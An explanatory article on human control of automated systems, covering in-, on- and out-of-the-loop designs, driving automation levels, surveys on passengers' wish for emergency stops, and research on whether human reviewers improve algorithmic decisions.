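# Human control of AI systems and emergency stops in driverless cars

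## What does it mean for a person to be in, on or out of the loop?

Human control of an automated system is a person's power to decide what the system does, to correct it or to stop it. Pilots have that power over autopilots, and most people would like to have it over any machine that acts for them. It is hard to provide in driverless cars, which move quickly among strangers and in some cases already carry paying passengers. The people with most reason to stop one, such as a rider in the back seat or a police officer in the road, often can't reach a brake pedal.

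Engineers classify human control of an automated system by whether a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The loop is a control loop, the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, acts, senses the result and acts again, as a thermostat does. The phrase dates back to at least 1972, when Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace filed a US patent on automated aircraft control that described leaving the controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes.

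### What happens if the person does nothing

The designs differ in what the system does if the person does not respond. With a human in the loop, the system waits to take a given action until a person decides or approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person, who is watching, steps in. With a human out of the loop, no person is deciding or monitoring in time to affect the action, so the system acts whether or not anyone objects.

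On-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems look identical as long as nothing goes wrong, because the machine carries on in both. They differ in whether a person's objection would arrive in time and whether the machine would act on it. A system can move from on the loop to out of the loop with no change to its software, for example when the operator takes a phone call or a manager gives one operator a dozen machines to watch instead of two.

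The test also works better on single actions than on whole machines. Driving, for example, contains several nested loops. Choosing a route takes minutes or hours, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds or minutes, and steering and braking go on from moment to moment. A rider who types in a destination is in the loop for the route and out of it for everything else.

### Where the terms come from

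The thinking behind the phrase comes from research on remote control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, especially as supervisors of partly autonomous machines. This relation is called supervisory control, by comparison with an office in which a boss gives general instructions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The human supervisor of a machine plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns for the next round. One of the simplest cases is a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying over and presses the "door open" button. The doors close unless the operator acts, so the operator is on the loop.

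In the debate over autonomous weapons, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop matters morally and legally. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classed robotic weapons as in the loop if they select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on the loop if they do so under an operator who can override them, and out of the loop if they need no human input. It also counted a weapon as out of the loop if supervision is too limited to have any practical effect, a qualification that matters for cars too. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured fully autonomous weapons, agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamps each attack provides no effective oversight.

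Two days after that report came out, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, which used its own terms. Under the current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched these categories to in, out of and on the loop respectively, but noted that the fit is imperfect because the Directive's "autonomous" weapons include the supervised ones. The Directive classifies weapons mainly by whether a human or the weapon selects the target, and only secondarily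 by whether an operator is supervising.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft not select new targets by itself if communications were lost. It allowed supervised weapons to select and attack targets unless a person intervened, but only in local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one by one. These weapons could never select humans as targets. The Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles, is an example of a supervised weapon. Its designer puts the person on the loop because a missile would arrive before the person could approve the shot.

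The choice between keeping a person in the loop and on the loop is still open. A revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes current practice as human in the loop but also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, while the quoted passage describes a possible future in which the system acts without waiting for a person. The definitions are also unsettled. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in US policy.

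### The same words, applied to drivers

Researchers who study drivers wanted to know what automation does to the person in the seat, so their definitions describe that person. A group of specialists from Europe, North America and Japan defined the states by whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop. One who monitors without physically controlling the car is on the loop. One who is not monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Monitoring requires the driver to understand what is going on and how it is likely to develop, as well as to look. The group also treated the states as regions on a scale, since a system that steers while feeding forces back through the wheel keeps the driver partly involved.

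These definitions conflict with the earlier ones in at least two places. One is when a car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to tap a lever. By the silence test, the driver is in the loop because the car won't change lanes without their approval. The driving definition counts a person as in the loop only if they are physically driving, so the same driver is on the loop because the car does the steering.

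The second clash is that the weapons vocabulary mostly classifies designs, while the driving vocabulary classifies a person's state at a given moment. Someone who reads messages when they should be supervising automated steering is out of the loop as a driver, even though the design still puts a human on the loop. Someone can also be out of the loop by daydreaming at the wheel of a car with no automation. A crash report that places the driver "on the loop" could therefore mean that the driver was watching, or only that the driver was supposed to be watching.

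### Levels of driving automation

Car makers and policymakers more often use numbered levels of automation. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines them in J3016, which is technically the same text as ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation under all conditions a human driver could manage. They depend on who performs the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road, and on who serves as the fallback when something goes wrong.

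An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that drives the car within set conditions, such as a mapped city centre or a motorway in heavy traffic, without a human driving or supervising. The term covers only levels 3 to 5. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation at any level, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

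At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is also the fallback, who has to catch whatever the system misses, possibly with no warning. At level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task and the person may stop watching, but must be ready to resume driving (a *takeover*) when the system requests it. If the person fails to respond, the car may make a *stop in path*, a controlled stop in its current lane. At level 4 the ADS is its own fallback. When it cannot or should not continue, as in the standard's example of a complete power failure, it tries to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state, and needs no help from anyone inside.

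A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer a level 3 feature on the motorway and a level 2 feature elsewhere. The feature's design also determines the person's role, so under the standard, someone who ignores the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The level therefore indicates who should be watching the road, but it can't be used to tell whether anyone is doing so.

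Brooke and Visnic reported in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* that the 2021 revision clarified the difference between levels 3 and 4 and added definitions for remote support. *Remote assistance* is advice or answers that a distant person sends to the car while the ADS keeps driving. *Remote driving* is direct control of steering, braking or speed from a distance. The scheme still has many critics. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels and found that what the taxonomy offers doesn't match what those people understand or need. They also concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

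### A fourth arrangement: the machine asks

The three loop designs do not cover every level of driving automation. At level 2, the human is on the loop. When a level 4 car drives with nobody at the wheel, the human seems to be out of the loop. Level 3 fits none of the three designs, because the person neither approves the car's actions nor watches them, but the design still depends on that person. A driverless taxi whose software sends a question to a remote helper when it meets something unusual does not fit either. In both cases the machine decides when to involve the human, an arrangement that could fairly be called "human on call".

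Until the car makes a request, the person's silence has no effect and the car keeps driving. For silence after a request, the designer must have chosen a default, usually to wait or to stop. US weapons policy contains the same mechanism. Under the 2023 Directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

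One person on call can serve many machines if most of them need no help most of the time. The weakness of this arrangement is that the person hears only about problems the software detects. If a car misreads a street with high confidence, it sends no request for help. A person on the loop, who is watching the car, could at least in principle catch that error.

### One blocked lane, four ways

Suppose a delivery van is parked in the lane on a narrow two-way street, and a car can pass it only by crossing the centre line. The car is travelling at 30 km/h, a little over 8 metres per second, when its sensors detect the van 50 metres ahead, so it would reach the van in about six seconds. The other timings here are round figures for illustration.

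With a human in the loop, the car stops behind the van, displays a proposal to pass, and pulls out only after a person has looked and approved. An attentive person might need three or four seconds to do this, and an oncoming vehicle may have filled the gap by then, so the software has to check again before the car moves. If the person doesn't respond, the car waits until the van leaves, which is probably safe for the car's occupants but holds up the traffic behind them.

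When a human is on the loop, the car signals and begins to pull out without waiting for approval, and the person acts only to stop it, by braking or steering back. The person may have two seconds between the indicator's first blink and the car crossing the line. If they do nothing, the car passes the van, which is usually what everyone wanted, but it will drive at an oncoming cyclist if the software has failed to detect one.

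With the person out of the loop, the car makes the same manoeuvre at the same speed, but without those two seconds. A passenger may well see the cyclist but has no way to act in time. If the software finds no safe way past and abandons the trip, the car reaches its minimal risk condition by stopping behind the van, where it becomes a second obstruction.

A human on call gets involved only if the software registers a problem. If it computes a safe path, the car passes the van without contacting anyone. If it cannot tell whether the van has parked or is about to move off, the car stops and sends pictures and a question to a remote helper. The helper has to open the request, make sense of a street they were not watching, and reply. If this takes twenty seconds, it is more than three times as long as the car had on its approach, so the arrangement works only because the car can stop before asking.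 If the helper does not reply, the car stays where it is. In a level 3 car, the request goes to the person in the driver's seat, who must take over. If they do not respond, the car may stop in its lane. Neither car sends a request about the cyclist, because the software has not detected them.

### Who may intervene

The person who steps in may be at the wheel, in the back seat, in a distant office or standing in the road. The system's design assigns a role to only some of these people.

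| Person | Where they are | What they can do | What the design expects of them | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver's seat, level 2 or 3 | Steer, brake, take over | Level 2: watch throughout (on the loop). Level 3: respond to requests (on call) | Level 2: the car carries on, errors included. Level 3: after an unanswered request, it may stop in path |
| Safety driver, whose employer pays them to intervene when a self-driving car errs | Driver's seat | Steer, brake, take over | Watch throughout (on the loop) | The car carries on, errors included |
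| Passenger who cannot drive the car | Any seat | Order a stop, if the car has a passenger emergency stop | Nothing (out of the loop unless they use the control) | No effect |
| Remote helper | A distant office | Answer questions (remote assistance) or, in some systems, control the car (remote driving) | For assistance, reply when asked (on call) | The car waits or stops |
| Emergency official, such as a police officer or firefighter | Outside the car | Signal to the car, or have its operator stop or move it | No fixed role in the driving | The car follows its own plan |

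## Why do people want to be able to override a machine?

Passengers in a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, have no part in the driving, but most people say they would want the option to take over. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, analysed a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. Three in four agreed that they wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. In an Australian survey of 562 people, three-quarters wanted cars to keep an option for human driving.

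In May 2018, Cox Automotive, a US car-services company, surveyed 1,250 consumers online and found that 84% wanted the option to drive even in a self-driving car (F&I and Showroom, *Study*, 2018), while only 16% would have felt comfortable without it (ITS Digest, *Increasing Awareness Causing Public to Rethink Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018). Most people in Cox's latest survey still want the option (Marketplace, *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 2026). In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 73% of Americans said they would rather own a car that they drive themselves, compared with 75% in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*), though some of them may just like driving.

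It is easy to say yes when a survey asks whether you would want to take control "if something goes wrong". The phrase describes a car that has already failed, and respondents don't have to consider the price of the control or the chance that they would make things worse. The questions also lump together people with at least five different motives, only some of which a stop button would satisfy. These motives include fear that the machine will err, emergencies that have nothing to do with driving, responsibility for the outcome, the wish to choose the route and stopping place, and the comfort of having a control within reach even if one never uses it.

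### Fear that the machine will err

Many people are afraid of self-driving cars. In January 2025 the US motoring organisation AAA found that, in a sample of 888 drivers, 61% were afraid of the cars, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one (Kothari, 2025, *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis*). More than half (53%) said they wouldn't ride in one (Gaudet, 2025, *Americans Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars Says AAA Survey*).

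For *Driverless Cars* (2026), the pollster YouGov gave 1,112 US adults a list of possible disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one that has a human driver. In that May 2026 survey, 59% worried about technical malfunctions and 53% about difficulty with unexpected situations. JD Power, a consumer research company, found similar concerns among 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026. In its *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), 60% named personal safety and 58% named emergency handling.

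Distrusting the machine is slightly different from wanting to control it, though. YouGov also asked whether a car driven by an average person or a driverless car is "currently safer to ride in", and 65% picked the human driver and 7% the driverless car. When the human driver was the respondent, the split was 72% to 8%. Most of the preference for a human driver therefore exists even when the respondent isn't driving. A passenger in an ordinary taxi can't reach the brake either, but may still prefer it to a driverless one because a person is driving.

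Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, studied when people in a self-driving car would intervene. They recruited 206 licensed drivers online and asked them to imagine sitting in the driver's seat. In one scenario, another car merges dangerously close on a busy highway. In the other, the self-driving car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason until a school comes into view. After each scenario, participants chose a response, ranging from letting the car drive to taking over, and the researchers scored it from 0 to 3 by how much automation it accepted.

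People who trusted the car more also tended to let it do more, with a correlation of 0.58 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Trust on the highway also correlated with trust near the school, again at 0.58, but the amount of automation people accepted in one scenario was practically unrelated to the amount they accepted in the other. This suggests that the wish to intervene depends more on what is happening on the road than on a general taste for control, although crude scoring could also hide a link. The analysis is preliminary, and the participants were looking at still pictures, with nothing at stake.

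Real riders describe the same fear more vividly. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China, aged 19 to 29, in late 2025 and took 22 rides themselves. One user described "a sense of helplessness arising from the inability to intervene" if something went wrong. The first author felt it too when a car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher wanted to stop the car and get out but could see no emergency button, and eventually found a phone icon on the screen. Customer service answered, and a remote driver took over and stopped the car, but nobody explained what had happened. When the researchers looked more closely at other cars, they found an SOS button above the front passenger seat in one company's fleet, but nothing in the car explained it.

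Many people say they would object to driverless cars even if the cars never erred. In a 2026 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 32% would still choose a human driver if robotaxis were both cheaper and guaranteed to be safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* reports that 42% would still refuse a robotaxi if assured that the cars were 100% safe. Fear of a crash probably doesn't explain all of this resistance. Some respondents probably didn't believe the guarantee, but others may want company or want to protect drivers' jobs.

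### Emergencies that have nothing to do with driving

A passenger can have an emergency, such as a heart attack, even when the car is driving perfectly. In August 2024, JD Power asked 3,000 people nationally and 773 in five cities where robotaxis were operating what the ideal robotaxi service should offer. Respondents rated an emergency button among the most important items. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) describes a button that connects the rider with local emergency services, not one that stops the car. Respondents also wanted the service to share their location with the authorities.

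Part of the worry is about other people. Batur and Pendyala found that 25% of US adults would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, but only 16% would if they shared it with strangers. The respondents weren't asked why, but one plausible reason is that an ordinary taxi has a driver who can see what is happening and intervene. In the YouGov poll, 49% counted the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, but 29% counted a lower risk of harm from a human driver as an advantage. One woman whom Deng and He interviewed had been in late-night disputes with taxi drivers and felt safer without a driver.

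There is less evidence on fire and sudden illness, and most of it comes from interviews. One robotaxi user wanted a physical button to call for rescue after an accident or in extreme weather, because a request sent through the screen might fail if the network did. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a woman with low vision worried about being unable to get out if the doors were locked after a crash. These people want someone to come and help them, or to be able to open the door. Stopping the car may be a necessary first step, but it could be the wrong one for a passenger having a stroke, who needs the car to go to a hospital.

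### Who gets the blame

People also want control because they expect to be held responsible for what happens. In an earlier AAA survey, 57% wanted to know clearly who would be legally responsible for a crash with a self-driving car, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Of YouGov's respondents, 40% saw confusion over liability as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

One of the Chinese robotaxi users thought that if the car hit someone, the passenger might be responsible, since there was no driver and the car was following the passenger's instructions. Another watched the road more closely in a robotaxi than in an ordinary taxi, where passengers usually leave that to the driver. If people feel responsible for a car they can't influence, they have an obvious reason to want a brake.

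But the second of these riders drew the opposite conclusion about a speed setting. She reasoned that if she chose a higher speed and the car failed to react in time, the accident would be entirely her responsibility, so it might be safer not to choose. The same argument could apply to a stop button, since a passenger who doesn't press it has, in a sense, let the car carry on. People who mainly worry about blame may be better served by a clear law on who is responsible than by a control.

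### Choosing the route and where to stop

Many of the overrides riders want are ordinary and don't require a steering wheel. "Limited ability to adjust route" bothered 36% in the YouGov poll, and people in the JD Power study rated setting the route beforehand among the most important features. The users Deng and He interviewed complained that they couldn't ask the car to wait while they bought a bottle of water, or tell it to pull forward a little. One had to get out beside 200 metres of guardrail and walk along the road next to moving traffic.

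Although the same users had no control over the trip, they often felt more in control than they would in an ordinary taxi, because they could set the temperature, choose the music and open the windows without negotiating with a driver.

Ma and colleagues held focus groups in Australia with 16 blind and partially sighted passengers, partly on the road in a people carrier whose human driver stayed silent to imitate automation. For these participants, control meant a say in decisions such as detours and rerouting. If told of an accident ahead, one wanted to be able to ask whether there was another way. They asked to be "in the loop" on such decisions but did not want constant announcements, which some found stressful or even mocking.

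The researchers excluded anyone with a valid driving licence, so taking the wheel was hardly an option for the participants. Even so, a few wanted to sit in the driver's seat. One man, blind from birth, dreamed of having some control and knowing what driving felt like. He wanted control for the experience rather than to correct the car's mistakes.

### The comfort of a control that nobody uses

One of the Uppsala participants thought the car was doing what it should but "would be happier that I can take over if necessary". This feeling has an old experimental basis. In *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969), the psychologists David Glass, Jerome Singer and Lucy Friedman exposed people to unpredictable bursts of loud noise. They gave some of them a button that would end the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. The participants with the button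 left it alone and heard the same noise as the others, yet afterwards they persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

A little control can also make people willing to use a machine that they would otherwise reject. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had already found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether giving people some control would reduce this aversion. Participants estimated how well high-school students had done on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy, and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

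When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second experiment, 47% chose the model when no adjustment was allowed and around 70% when some was, with little difference between limits of 10, 5 and 2 points. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount. The researchers accepted that people's changes often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but argued that this may be acceptable if more people then use the algorithm.

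Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) replicated the main result in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people use an algorithm more readily when they can alter its output, but that letting people influence the input had only a limited effect. If that carries over to cars, choosing a driving style before the trip would reassure passengers less than being able to correct the car on the way.

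That is a big assumption. The forecasters had plenty of time and were changing numbers on a screen, and the worst outcome for them was a smaller bonus. Adjusting a forecast by two points is also much more like asking a car to slow down a little than ordering an emergency stop.

A control may comfort people because they overrate what they can do with it. Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) is the usual reference for this idea. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others took the one they were given. When a colleague later asked to buy the ticket, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer concluded that choosing, like other features of games of skill, makes people too confident of success in games of chance.

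*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), by Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons, casts some doubt on the idea that choosing gives people a false sense of control. In its 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it really did make that outcome more likely. When it seemed to, this was because some participants already believed the options differed. So it would be too quick to dismiss the wish for an override as an illusion, especially since braking, unlike choosing a lottery ticket, can change the outcome. People may overestimate how well they would use the brake, but that is a separate question about skill and attention.

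### Do people still want it after a ride?

Few survey respondents have ever been in a driverless car, so their answers may reflect unfamiliarity. But the wish for manual control does not fade with experience, as it should if unfamiliarity explained it. Comfort does grow with experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found a 35-point gap in comfort between riders and others, and there are similar gaps elsewhere.

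| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% | Batur and Pendyala |
| Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% | Pew Research Center |
| Confident riding in a fully automated car | 76% | 20% | JD Power, 2024 |
| Want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong | About three in four | About three in four | Batur and Pendyala |

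The first three rows don't prove that riding makes people comfortable, because the people who try a robotaxi are not typical. In the Batur and Pendyala data, they are disproportionately men, aged 25 to 44, with graduate degrees and high incomes, and people who were terrified presumably didn't ride. Cox came closer to measuring a change by asking riders directly, and 83% said their perception had improved after a ride. But Cox's figures call for some caution, because 18% of Americans in its survey had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, compared with 5% in Pew's survey and 7% in Batur and Pendyala's.

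The last row is more striking because riders chose to travel without a driver and mostly feel comfortable doing so, yet they want manual control as much as everyone else. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps riders want the control as a precaution, without expecting to need it.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025, according to Deng and He, and its passengers can't drive the cars. The low price helps, with one user paying seven or eight yuan for a trip that would cost about 30 by taxi. These riders would like manual control but will ride without it. The number of rides doesn't show whether a control would bring in the people who stay away. To find out, an operator would have to offer the same ride at the same fare with and without one, and compare the bookings.

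### Does it follow that cars should have an override?

The popularity of a stop control is a reason to take the wish for one seriously, and passengers have a further claim because their own safety is at stake. An industry consortium already recommends fitting a stop control for passengers. But the surveys measure what people want, not whether using the control would make passengers safer.

These findings also do not support any one device. Researchers asked those 8,567 Americans about taking manual control, which requires a steering wheel and pedals. These would not help a blind passenger, a child or someone who has been drinking, and some of these people stand to gain most from a car that drives itself. A call button, a door that opens from inside and a way to change the destination would meet several of the wishes that people describe in interviews, without letting a passenger interfere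 with the steering.

Reassurance is the hardest case. A button meant to reassure passengers still has to work. The noise experiment suggests that a button can help people who never press it, so a company could in principle install one connected to nothing, but the first passenger to press it in an emergency would discover that it didn't work. The button also has to be safe when a passenger presses it out of panic, by accident or against the wishes of everyone else in the car.

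## Do AI systems decide better with a human checking them?

A person who checks a machine's decisions can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right. Checking therefore improves results only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it. The person's overall accuracy doesn't determine this, because a less accurate person who overrules the machine only when certain can help more than a more accurate one who does so too readily.

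### The break-even point

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and corrects 30 of the errors, but also reverses 10 correct decisions. That leaves 30 errors, made up of the 20 the reviewer missed and the 10 new ones. If the reviewer had reversed 30 correct decisions instead of 10, there would be 50 errors, the same as with no review. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

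Being right in more than half of one's overrides sounds easy, but the reviewer has 950 chances to spoil a correct decision and only 50 to fix a wrong one. To break even, they must be 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. In general, if the machine gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and reverses a share *r* of the correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors when

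*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*

As the machine improves, *e* shrinks and the condition becomes harder to meet. In the last row of this table, the reviewer has the same *c* and *r* as in the top row, but the machine makes only 10 errors, and the review adds more errors than it removes.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
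| 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 (break-even) |
| 50 | 30 | 45 | 65 |
| 10 | 6 | about 10 | about 14 |

Counting errors this way treats them as equally bad, but they seldom are. If missing an error is ten times as bad as reversing a correct decision, catching those 30 errors would justify up to 300 wrong reversals. A passenger who stops a car unnecessarily may lose a minute, but failing to stop may kill a cyclist. So even a reviewer who often intervenes unnecessarily can be worth having where stopping is safe.

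### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines overrides outside the laboratory, in bail decisions in a US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct and recommended release or detention, but judges could disagree. They overrode the algorithm for 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

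A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random.

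The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They gave more weight to relevant facts that it did not use, such as drug or alcohol problems and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not have identified the better reviewers by seniority.

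### People, machines and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual starting point for judging whether the bail result is typical. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined, and together the experiments gave 370 effect sizes. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

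Combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations beat the better of the two by 0.19, but that gain could be due to chance because it is based on only 34 effect sizes.

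Who was better to begin with mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding the people made results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research group show the contrast, since the AI was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
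| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, the person had the final say. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. People's changes to the AI's answers did more harm than good with the hotel reviews, but clearly helped overall with the birds.

The comparison is demanding because the better performer, human or AI, is identified only after the results are known. An organisation choosing in advance may not know whether its staff or its software will do better. If the law or common sense rules out leaving the AI to decide alone, the relevant comparison is with people working alone, and they usually did better with the AI's help.

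Newer models have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature on generative AI and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by late October 2026. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they fell short of the better performer by 0.35. The margins of error for that figure and the earlier 0.23 overlap, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown. The agents may also have misread some papers, as the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. Many of the models were probably already out of date, because the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed work.

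Results were better when the person and the AI divided the task between them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the bail study, in which the good judges contributed something the algorithm didn't have.

In medicine, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, although such tests cover only part of what doctors do.

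Another difficulty is that an accurate AI leaves few errors for people to correct. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. When their answers were combined according to each one's confidence, accuracy was 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI's alone.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks that AI found hard, such as detecting deception or unsafe plans. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 items and used the most common answer among three people for each item. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Siding with the people at every disagreement would therefore have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. Always choosing the correct side would have raised it to 78.0%, but no method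 the researchers tried came close to this consistently. Even when they chose the best rule in hindsight for each of 260 set-ups, the result was on average 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who check machines are prone to two related failings. *Automation complacency* occurs when a person monitors a machine less closely because it is usually right. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), this happens when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Safety drivers are clearly at risk. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an omission error) or to follow bad advice despite signs that it is wrong (a commission error).

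Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and a real one may err less often, so the experiment measures only how people respond to bad advice.

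A reviewer who caught errors at the inexperienced readers' rate would find only about 10 of the machine's 50, and would cancel that benefit by reversing just over 1% of its correct decisions.

Shi and colleagues found something similar. When people chose from three possible answers given by an AI, their accuracy on the items the AI got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% unaided. Their accuracy on the items it got right rose, so their overall score hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem. The researchers did not design this as a strict test of cause and effect, but the loss is especially serious for oversight because a checker is there to catch the AI's mistakes.

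### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change the system's accuracy, but having one may do harm by misleading other people about the system. *Humanwashing* (2026) compares the "human in the loop" label to greenwashing, because a company can use the label to make a product look good without disclosing its flaws.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the fullest version of this argument. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most of the research suggests that people can't do this reliably, and training and explicit instructions to verify the output do not eliminate automation bias. Green therefore argues that such rules give false comfort, help governments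 adopt systems they should have rejected, and shift blame from the officials who chose the system to frontline staff with little power over it.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it regularly, they should improve it or stop using it. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

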